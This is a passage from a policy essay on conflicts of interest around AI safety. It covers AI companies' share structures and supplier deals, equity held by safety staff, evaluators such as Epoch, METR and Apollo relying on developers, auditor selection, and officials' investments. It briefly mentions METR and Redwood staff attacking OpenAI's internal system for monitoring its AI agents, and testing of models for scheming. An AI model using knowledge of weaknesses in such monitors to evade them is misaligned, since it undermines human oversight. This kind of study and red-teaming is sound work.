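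Even investors may be able to do less with the information than the rules presuppose. The attorneys general wrote that only full transparency would let their states' pension funds make informed decisions about buying OpenAI's shares. In the same letter, they warned that the funds would probably be "forced buyers" because they own index funds that would have to include a company of OpenAI's size. A forced buyer cannot respond to a disclosure by declining to buy, but it can still sue if the company misleads it, or vote against directors if its shares carry enough votes to matter.

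Much larger sums flow between OpenAI and its investors. According to The Next Web, about 72 per cent of what OpenAI spends to deliver its services (its cost of revenue) goes to related parties such as Microsoft, a major shareholder and major supplier. Weinberg reports in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that OpenAI was also due to own about 3 per cent of Cerebras in return for ordering chips and lending the company money. Altman praised Cerebras's chips in a video promoting its share sale, when both he and OpenAI stood to gain.

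These deals matter to safety because they mostly create incentives against delay. Suppliers of chips and power do better the faster AI companies expand, so someone who owns shares in a supplier has a reason to dislike a long delay, even without owning shares in the AI company itself. None of these deals is evidence that OpenAI has released an unsafe model.

### What Anthropic's filing shows

Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 and amended the filing several times in November. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, which separate voting power from financial ownership to an unusual degree.

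| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
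| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's attempt to put people without a financial interest in charge of choosing the board. Anthropic describes it as "intended to operate as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees" who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. This goes beyond disclosure because the company has tried to avoid the conflict of interest instead of telling investors about it.

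At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation holds the equivalent power. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation's directors do not personally own this stake, but a safety decision that hurt OpenAI's value would leave them with less to give away. Anthropic's trust has no financial interest of this kind, because its shares carry no economic rights.

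It is less certain how far the trust could restrain Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. If this is right, the people who could overrule the trustees also have the most to gain from a rising share price. Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but this does not extend to the directors they choose, since companies commonly pay directors partly in shares.

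A founder who sells shares to end a conflict of interest normally loses control of the company. The single Class F share held by Anthropic's founders may avoid this problem. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes however many ordinary shares they own, so in principle they could sell or give away their financial stakes and still run the company. The cover of the filing does not oblige them to do so. Even if a conflict is disclosed, new shareholders cannot outvote the founders.

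According to contracts described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), two charities that own shares have given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, irrevocable authority to vote them. Under the contracts, employees also lose their Class E voting shares if they join a rival, which removes a conflict of interest without anyone having to declare it.

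### Investors who are also suppliers

Anthropic's largest commercial partners have several roles in its business. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion, about six times as much, on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google has an option to buy another $10 billion of shares. Cloud marketplaces, where customers buy Anthropic's models through a cloud provider, accounted for 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

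Amazon has agreed to cap its stake in Anthropic at 12 per cent, and the partners' Class N shares have no votes. These limits stop an investor from forcing a decision at a shareholders' meeting. They do less to limit the influence of a company that supplies both money and computing power, which Anthropic cannot easily replace. They may also make partners less visible, because a shareholder whose stake is entirely non-voting does not count as an insider under the 5 per cent test, although large supply contracts must still appear in the filing.

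Google's interest is harder to interpret than Amazon's. As an investor and supplier, Google gains when Anthropic grows, but it also sells competing models, Gemini, and that business gains when Anthropic falls behind. A regulator who heard that Google was urging Anthropic to delay a release could not tell from Google's shareholding whether it was being cautious or trying to hold back a competitor.

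The funding conditions deserve more attention. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Suppose, using invented figures, that Google would owe Anthropic $5 billion if Anthropic's revenue reached a certain level by the end of June, and that holding back a new model for three months would make Anthropic miss the target. The delay would then cost Anthropic sales and put the $5 billion at risk. A safety regulator who knew the target and the date could examine release decisions in the spring especially closely.

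Anthropic blacked out the targets, which securities rules allow when a company treats information as private or confidential and it is not material. An investor may well not need the exact number, since the prospectus gives overall results and risks. A safety regulator needs both the number and the date to judge when the pressure to release models will be strongest. The SEC can ask for an unredacted copy, but a safety regulator has no automatic right to one.

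The November amendments give a better idea of the general pressure. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter and had commitments of $895.4 billion for computing power, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments stretch over many years and Anthropic expects to grow, so these figures do not imply that it is about to run out of money. But it needs to grow a great deal to meet its commitments, and a long pause would make that harder. The filing made this much easier to work out for anyone assessing the company's promises to put safety first.

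Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, set a price range of $70 to $78 for 825 million shares, or about $61 billion at the midpoint. Existing shareholders were selling less than 3 per cent of those shares, and the company was selling the rest. The amendment did not change the founders' votes or the trust's role.

Anthropic wrote the filing for people deciding whether to buy shares, not for regulators, which limits what regulators can learn from it. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Emphasizing how much profit the company would give up might put investors off, though leaving out serious risks could bring lawsuits.

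### Should people who assess safety own shares?

The attorneys general objected that Altman owns too little of OpenAI, whereas people debating AI safety usually worry that the employees who judge whether a model is safe own too much of the company that plans to sell it.

One argument for giving safety staff shares is that AI companies compete hard for a small number of experts, so a safety team paid much less than everyone else would struggle to recruit and might have less influence inside the company. Supporters can also argue that shareholders have a reason to avoid disasters, because a serious accident would lower the share price.

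To see how far the second argument holds, suppose an employee who owns $5 million of shares must advise on a release. Delaying it by three months would lower the share price by 4 per cent, costing the employee $200,000. Releasing it now carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would make the shares worthless, an expected loss of $50,000. Judging only by the value of the shares, the employee would favour release unless the chance of an accident exceeded 4 per cent.

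A larger holding strengthens the temptation but does not change that threshold, because it raises both losses in the same proportion. The harm to everyone else is not limited to the value of the shares, which is the most an employee can lose, so a 3 per cent chance of a catastrophe would be acceptable to the shareholder and far too high for the public.

Shares can also affect whether people speak up. In its exit agreements, OpenAI once threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. The news site Vox reported this in May 2024, and OpenAI then dropped the terms. Disclosure worked quickly in that case, probably because the practice was embarrassing, easy to understand and easy to end.

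In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal had put that sale at risk. They may have acted out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had handled things badly. But a board that wanted to overrule a chief executive on safety would face staff with the same financial reason to object.

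Paying safety assessors entirely in cash would remove most of this conflict. Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, could presumably afford it. Some assessors would refuse because they would miss out if the shares rose sharply. As a compromise, the company could fix the cash value of their shares before each assessment begins, so that the verdict could not change what they receive for them. Changing the form of pay would still leave assessors wanting to keep their jobs and their colleagues' goodwill.

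A company could also let its safety staff keep their shares but give the final decision to people who own none. Anthropic's trust loosely resembles this, but its trustees choose directors rather than approve models. A closer version would be a small release committee whose members hold no shares and serve fixed terms. They would depend on the staff for information, so the staff's bias could still influence them, but they would have less reason to go along with it.

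### What a safety regulator would still need

The disclosures of 2026 would partly help a regulator decide how far to trust a company's claim that its new model is safe. They show that almost $30 billion of Brockman's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, that Altman's largest known interest is in energy, and that Anthropic has promised to buy a huge amount of computing power. They do not identify who at either company judged a particular model or what those people owned.

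The regulator would also need to know what a recusal had covered. Altman's testimony shows that describing someone as recused can leave out a lot, which emerged only when a lawyer asked about it in court. A short record of who proposed a decision, who argued for it, who left the room and who voted would show the regulator whether a conflicted person had influenced the decision before stepping aside.

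A company could disclose both in a confidential statement sent with each safety report. The statement would list the people who made the release decision, their financial interests and any funding targets that fell within the next few months. None of the three state laws on frontier developers requires one. Preparing it would take some work, and staff might resent revealing their finances. But the regulator would have it before the model came out, and the company could not delay the statement by postponing a share sale.

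The regulator would also need some power to respond. The House committee could ask for documents, the SEC can delay a share sale until a filing is complete, and investors can sue over a misleading filing, but these remedies all concern money or candour. If the statement showed that everyone who had approved a model stood to lose millions from a delay, the regulator would need to be able to order a second assessment by people without that financial stake.

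## Evaluators and auditors who depend on the companies they assess

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, which Epoch kept private so that developers could not train their models on the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a model that solved about 25 per cent of them, while models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2 per cent (Fortune, 2025).

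The same day, a new version of Epoch's paper on FrontierMath thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Few readers could have guessed from this that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could read most of the problems and solutions.

Many of the mathematicians did not know either. In January 2025, one of Epoch's contractors complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. According to The Decoder's summary of the post, most contributors had believed that only Epoch would use their work. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, but OpenAI, which stood to gain most from a high score, could read them.

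Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied under the post that Epoch had made a mistake. He wrote that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source". Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company.

Epoch AI then published the main terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role, asked for it before the November announcement, and received it only in time for the launch of o3. But the contract had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, so Epoch shared responsibility with OpenAI for the lack of disclosure.

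### What earlier disclosure would have changed

If Epoch had named OpenAI from the start, the mathematicians could have refused to take part. Some LessWrong commenters thought contributors had seen the benchmark as a warning system for dangerous abilities and would not have wanted to help a developer build more capable models.

Journalists would also have had a reason to ask, on the day of the o3 announcement, whether anyone outside OpenAI had checked the score, and no one had. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote in January that he believed the result but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. When Epoch tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the gap does not prove the original figure false.

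Disclosure would not have taken away OpenAI's access. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, but only verbally, and one contributor asked how anybody could check. Access can also help a developer that keeps such a promise, because it can test several versions of a model in private and announce the best score. If ten versions could each solve 20 per cent of such problems on average, the best of them would score about 23 or 24 per cent on a set of 300 by luck alone. That difference could decide a close contest between two companies, though it could not explain a rise from 2 to 25 per cent.

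Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems to guard against misuse. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own the questions, and called for a test on problems that nobody at the company had seen. His objection is a good one because a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them. Disclosure could have warned readers about this arrangement, but ending it would have required a different contract.

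Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to make that information public. The benchmark's current page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a fuller conflict-of-interest statement. This disclosure is far more informative than thanking OpenAI for its "support".

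The same page reports that Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of the problems. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12. There is no evidence that OpenAI's money caused the errors. But outsiders could not have found errors in the problems they were not allowed to see, so they had to trust Epoch to be careful as well as independent, and a funding statement does not show whether it was careful.

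### Dependence without a fee

OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath was an ordinary commission, which is fairly easy to describe once both sides agree to reveal it. Other kinds of dependence involve no payment to disclose. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, takes no money from AI companies but still depends on them in most of these other ways.

One form of dependence is free computing. METR says that it has "not accepted funding from AI companies" but uses "significant free tokens" for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Tokens are the units in which companies measure and charge for the use of their models. METR could probably afford to buy many of these tokens, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to *Updates*, its dated list of publications.

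Access is hard to replace, because an evaluator cannot get a company's unreleased models or internal records elsewhere. By early November 2026, METR's list of published work included eight assessments from that year of a particular company's models or safety work, six concerning Anthropic and two concerning OpenAI. Anthropic may simply have been more willing to give METR access. But if Anthropic withdrew that access, METR would lose the subject of much of its published work, and donors might see less reason to support it.

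Evaluators' staff may also hope to work for a developer. METR offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", according to its *Careers* page, which should make such a move less tempting. But a non-profit cannot offer shares, which have made many employees of AI companies rich.

Friendships are even harder to deal with. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers "No". Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gives METR, and that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered conflicted.

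The argument about friendships shows a risk of bias, but it doesn't show that METR has assessed any company leniently. It also shows disclosure working as its supporters hope, because Gyges, an outsider, used METR's own statement to challenge it. But Gyges would have had less to quote from an evaluator that had not disclosed its staff's friendships. If critics learn of such ties only from the evaluators that disclose them, disclosure will look like a bad policy to evaluators.

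An evaluator's donors can also have financial interests in AI companies. METR refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", but that wording does not cover outside investors. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn has also funded research on the dangers of AI for many years, so it is hard to say which way his interests would push an evaluator, and METR has many other donors. Still, a reader told only that METR relies on donations would not know that some of the money may come from people with a stake in the companies it assesses.

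### Two written policies

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people or pursue hidden goals, charges for its work. It published its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The table compares them with the summary on METR's website.

| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | None | Generally asks for "fair market value" |
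| Other support from developers | Free tokens and access to models | No separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
| Pay that depends on the result | Does not arise | Refused |
| Staff with a financial interest | Conflicts reduced "where possible" | Recused from that evaluation |
| Conflicts that remain | Disclosed in the report on each assessment | No published commitment to disclose them in reports |

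Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries, at least until other ways of paying evaluators become practical. This argument has some merit. Donors are generous to METR now, but philanthropy may not support as many evaluators as the world needs, and donors can stop giving. If evaluators accepted no fees, the work could be left to a few organisations that donors like.

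Apollo's refusal of pay that depends on the result removes the most direct incentive to write a favourable report, but not the hope of being hired again. Suppose an evaluator earns $400,000 for a report whatever its findings, and has a 90 per cent chance of another contract after a mild report but only 60 per cent after a harsh one. A harsh report then reduces its expected income from the next contract alone by $120,000. METR similarly risks losing access, but has no fee at stake.

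Readers could better judge the financial pressure on Apollo if it published the share of its income that comes from each developer, but its policy does not promise this. Apollo's rule for staff with a financial interest is firmer than METR's, which applies only "where possible" and so lets METR decide when to follow it. METR's promise to disclose any remaining conflicts still gives readers some protection.

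Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists its July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under "system cards", the documents that developers publish about their own models. When an outside evaluator's findings appear in a developer's system card, the evaluator can correct a misleading summary only if its contract lets it publish separately.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI has supported outside testing of unreleased models since GPT-4. In autumn 2026 the two leading companies went further and began placing evaluators inside their own organisations.

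In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic also supplied the team's equipment and workspace. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

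| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | What the company can do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment, workspace and access | Require narrow redactions, but not veto the report |
| Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture | Anthropic, in Accenture's case | Restrict publication more than it can with METR |
| OpenAI's four assessors | METR takes no fee; Apollo generally charges | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

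*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites the consulting firm Accenture's work for Anthropic as an example of an evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for. Anthropic says that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating" or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether a paid contractor meets that test depends on how much of its business comes from Anthropic. That share is probably small for a firm as large as Accenture, but the team that does the work may depend on the contract far more than the firm does.

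METR's first big report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and might help other developers move faster.

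This motive is both reasonable and commercial. A reader cannot tell how many of the deletions protected the public from a faster AI race and how many protected Anthropic from its competitors.

But METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It used that right at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's readers at least know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, whereas Epoch's contract in 2024 had hidden the existence of the arrangement.

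METR also disagreed with Anthropic publicly in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have written this. But the review cannot show whether METR would have been harsher if it had not needed Anthropic's cooperation, because nobody else saw the same evidence.

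Much of the redacted material also "had multiple plausible interpretations", according to METR. In the lawsuit experiments, people with a stake in the answer sincerely interpreted the same papers differently. Readers therefore depend most on METR's independence when they cannot examine the evidence themselves.

A delay can weaken a report as much as a redaction can. If OpenAI asks an assessor to wait until a model is on sale, the findings can still inform later decisions, but not the decision to release that model. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor that hopes to be invited back may find the request hard to refuse. Publishing the date the assessor finished its work alongside the publication date would show readers how long they had waited.

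Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but the evaluators are less independent. An AI company can stop inviting evaluators who write unwelcome reports, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisor away for writing one. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding will make it seem normal to evaluate models on the developers' terms. They point out that the companies largely control what evaluators test, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. Daily contact could also make evaluators more reluctant to imply that the people they work with are careless or dishonest.

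But keeping evaluators out of AI companies limits what they can find. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found a number of new weaknesses. Outsiders could not have done this because the system is internal. An evaluator who works inside a company and feels some loyalty to it may still discover more than a fully independent one who sees only the finished product.

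*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that organisations outside the leading companies evaluate AI capabilities. It calls for governments and philanthropists to fund more of this work, and names METR, Epoch, Apollo and RAND itself among the organisations already doing it. The recommendation would benefit RAND, which shows that public funding creates interests too. Evaluators would also still need the companies' permission for internal access.

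### Could a reader tell how independent a report was?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, states at the start that, except where noted, redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. When Anthropic planned changes to a report that METR had reviewed, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the process and how the two versions differed. Readers can compare the two reviews and consider whether Anthropic persuaded METR to withdraw anything.

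The rest of the information is scattered. METR's funding and free tokens are described on its website, the equipment and office space are mentioned in news coverage of Anthropic's announcement, and the social ties appear in a report that many readers will know only because a critic quoted it. A reader of a single assessment might have to look in four places to find all of this, and the search experiment in British healthcare suggests that few would.

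Some of an evaluator's ties to AI developers may never become public. METR sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation, and METR (2026) says this policy covers its funding and its relationships with AI companies as well as unreleased models. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with. This confidentiality protects secrets that developers would otherwise refuse to share, but it also means outsiders cannot be sure they have a full list of an evaluator's ties.

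A statement of half a page at the front of every assessment could cover most of what a reader needs:

- who chose the evaluator, and whether the company can end its access early;
- the fees, free computing and other support from the company, with their value and share of the evaluator's income;
- what the company removed, changed or delayed, and whether the conclusions depended on it;
- any staff on the assessment who own shares in the company, recently worked there, have applied to work there or live with someone who does;
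- any large donor known to own part of the company.

The evaluator would have to publish the value of its free tokens, which could reveal something about how it tests. A range would be enough, because readers mainly need to know whether the tokens are worth closer to 2 per cent of the evaluator's budget or 40 per cent.

Readers of an evaluation want to know how much the evaluator saw as well as whether it was independent, because an evaluator with no ties to the company may have seen very little. Brundage and colleagues propose labelling the extent of an audit with four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The next level requires more access to secret information and a broader examination of the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.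 Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

An evaluator's assurance level and its conflict statement can support opposite judgments about how far to trust it. One evaluator might reach the second level while relying on the developer for half its income, and another might take no money but remain at the first level because the developer showed it so little. A regulator would trust the dependent evaluator more if it saw only the assurance levels, and the other more if it saw only the conflict statements.

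### Choosing among honest auditors

Demand for auditors is about to rise quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The White House published the deadline on 3 December, leaving the companies four weeks to meet it. The commitment is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

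Each company will presumably pick its own auditor, and this can distort the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five unbiased auditors would put the chance of a serious accident from the same model at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 per cent, an average of 5 per cent. A company that can roughly predict their estimates can hire the auditor with the lowest. That auditor could have no conflicts of interest to declare, and the public would still get an estimate less than half the average.

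Disclosing the auditor's finances does nothing to stop a company from choosing the most optimistic of five auditors. Disclosing how the company chose might help a little, for example if it had to name every auditor it had approached. Random assignment, one of the changes tested together in the Gujarat pollution audits, would take the choice away from the company.

Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want a waiting period for people moving between audit work and the industry, in either direction. They call for urgent exploration of ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and Epoch, who know these problems at first hand and whose organisations would be subject to the rules.

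Evaluators have started to write their own standards. METR says that it contributed to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for access, transparency and independence in outside evaluations. When a developer offers poor terms, a small evaluator can object that they violate a shared standard, which is easier than accusing the developer of trying to influence the result. But because the standard is voluntary, the developer can still turn to an evaluator that ignores it.

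Kalkar and colleagues make a similar complaint about the whole field, which they say increasingly agrees on the conditions that independent evaluators need but has done little work on the institutions that would secure them. Their proposals include a fund that would stand between the companies that pay and the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators.

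Kalkar and colleagues also want to extend independent evaluation beyond the companies that build the largest models to businesses that use AI, such as employers that screen job applicants with it. That would give evaluators many more potential clients, so losing one developer would hurt them less. But the skills needed to test a hiring tool may not transfer to a frontier model, and a firm with many clients could still have only one or two that let it do frontier work.

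### Who would certify the auditors

Desai (2026), the head of an assessment firm, asks who audits the AI auditors in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune column on a "giant loophole" in the White House agreement. Fortune discloses that Desai's firm sells the accredited AI assurance services that the column discusses. From this brief note, readers can see where Desai's interest lies and take it into account without dismissing a sensible question.

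The AI companies may set up a standards body themselves. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing one for the industry. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with the other companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

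The claim that this body would certify auditors has weaker support. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes it to press reports that followed a second story in The Information. That story relied on unnamed sources, and The Next Web had not verified it. According to these reports, the companies hope to launch the body by early 2027. It would also set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, but nobody has yet explained how it would enforce them. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

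The planned AI body is reportedly modeled on Finra, the brokerage regulator. Unlike Finra, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, it would not answer to any government agency. If AI companies paid for it as brokers pay for Finra, an auditor that wrote a harsh report on a client could later have to renew its certificate with a body that the client helped pay for.

Brundage and colleagues instead recommend a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Kalkar and colleagues report that a California law passed in September 2026 lets a state agency designate qualified evaluators but does not require any developer to hire one. Under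 a bill in Congress, evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess large developers every six months.

Disclosing that AI companies founded the certifying body would achieve little, because the public would already know. The body would reveal more by publishing every decision to refuse or withdraw a certificate, along with its reasons and the auditor's recent findings. Outsiders could then check whether the auditors who lost their certificates had done poor work or had merely been strict.

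## Officials and expert advisers with stakes in AI companies

Government officials decide which AI rules to write, which chips companies may export and whether anyone has to act on an auditor's report. Some of them own shares in companies those decisions affect, and so do many of the experts who advise them. The two best-known American cases are David Sacks, an investor who became the White House's chief adviser on AI, and President Donald Trump. Journalists and campaigners have published a great deal about both men's investments, so there is some evidence of what publishing this information changed.

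### Whom the US rules cover

The main US conflict-of-interest law, which carries criminal penalties, requires officials to recuse themselves from any matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, unless they sell the investment or get a waiver. The official's agency decides whether to grant a waiver after consulting the Office of Government Ethics.

| | Senior full-time official | Part-time "special government employee" | President |
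|---|---|---|---|
| Financial report | Public | Usually confidential | Public |
| Must stay out of decisions that affect own investments | Yes, unless the agency grants a waiver | Yes, unless the agency grants a waiver | No |
| May take private pay for time spent on government work | No | Yes | The ban does not apply |
| Limit on service | None | 130 days in any 365 | Term of office |

In a letter to Sacks, eight members of Congress pointed out that part-time employees get looser rules because they are supposed to serve only briefly (Office of Senator Warren, 2025).

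Federal conflict-of-interest laws generally do not apply to the president (Axios, *Trumpworld's presidential gold rush*, 2026). The main law also exempts the vice president, members of Congress and federal judges. The president's exemption is practical, because nobody else can sign an executive order if the president steps aside. The president must still publicly report holdings and trades. Disclosure is therefore almost the only protection that applies, so the presidency is a good test of what disclosure can do alone.

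The White House's *Public Disclosures* page has a section for waivers, but anyone who wants a White House official's public financial report has to request it through a form and wait for an email.

### David Sacks and his waivers

Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm with stakes in hundreds of technology companies. In December 2024 Trump chose him to advise the White House on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks said he wanted to spend half his time guiding policy in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. As a special government employee, he could do this and remain a partner at Craft.

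Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was his, according to Weiss (2025). They had owned Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, and Sacks had shares in the crypto exchange Coinbase. He kept some stakes in private crypto companies, which are hard to sell. On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel gave him a waiver for matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry" (quoted in The Lever). It let him work on rules for the whole industry, rather than a contract or case involving one company.

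According to a letter from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, the White House accepted that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments. But it concluded that his private crypto stakes were not substantial enough to matter because they made up less than 3.8 per cent of his investment assets (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

Fortune (2025) put Sacks's net worth at about $2 billion. If his investments were worth that much, 3.8 per cent of them would be $76 million. For an official with $500,000 invested, the same percentage would be $19,000. Judging an interest by its share of a person's wealth therefore lets richer officials keep conflicts that are larger in dollar terms, though it makes some sense because a rich person may care less about any given sum.

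The published waiver showed the White House's reasoning, but outsiders could not check its numbers, including the 3.8 per cent figure, because Sacks's financial report was not public. Warren asked the Office of Government Ethics to release the report and to say whether it had supported the waiver. Trump had fired the office's director a month before the White House issued the waiver.

In June 2025 a second White House memo said that Sacks was also selling his stakes in leading AI developers and large cloud companies, including xAI and Meta (Axios, 2025). The New York Times then investigated what he and Craft had kept and counted 708 technology investments, including 449 in companies with ties to AI, according to Gizmodo's summary. It also found 438 companies labelled "software or hardware" that were enthusiastic about AI.

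A reader who saw only "software" next to a company's name could easily miss the conflict. But the number of stakes is a poor guide to how much money was involved, because a single large holding in xAI, which Sacks sold, might have been worth more to him than stakes in dozens of small start-ups.

Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance", according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had "actually cost" him "a lot of money". He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. He did sell investments, and doing so probably cost him money. The office's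 approval is weaker support for his defense because, according to the crypto waiver, the final decision belonged to the White House.

Many engineers and academics understand AI without having a share in 449 companies, and an investor can advise a government without running its AI policy. Fortune overlooked both options when it defended Sacks by asking who should shape AI policy, an experienced AI investor or someone like the elderly senator who once asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money.

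Campaigners immediately used the Times investigation against Sacks, and Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* called on him to resign. His friends in the industry attacked the newspaper. Soon afterwards Trump signed an executive order, long sought by Sacks, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered too onerous. Large AI companies and investors had also lobbied for the order, so Trump might well have signed it even if his adviser had no investments. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposed Sacks's policies, told NPR that he objected more to Sacks's judgement than to his conflicts of interest.

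Sacks's big sales came during the ethics review, when officials could refuse him a waiver. No comparable sale seems to have followed the newspaper investigation. Craft gave up its stake in BitGo, a crypto company, in 2026, but venture capital firms routinely sell stakes. In this case, then, the holdings changed through a mostly private process, and publicity mainly affected the debate over them. The prospect of publicity may still have influenced the review, because Sacks and the White House could expect reporters to look at whatever he kept.

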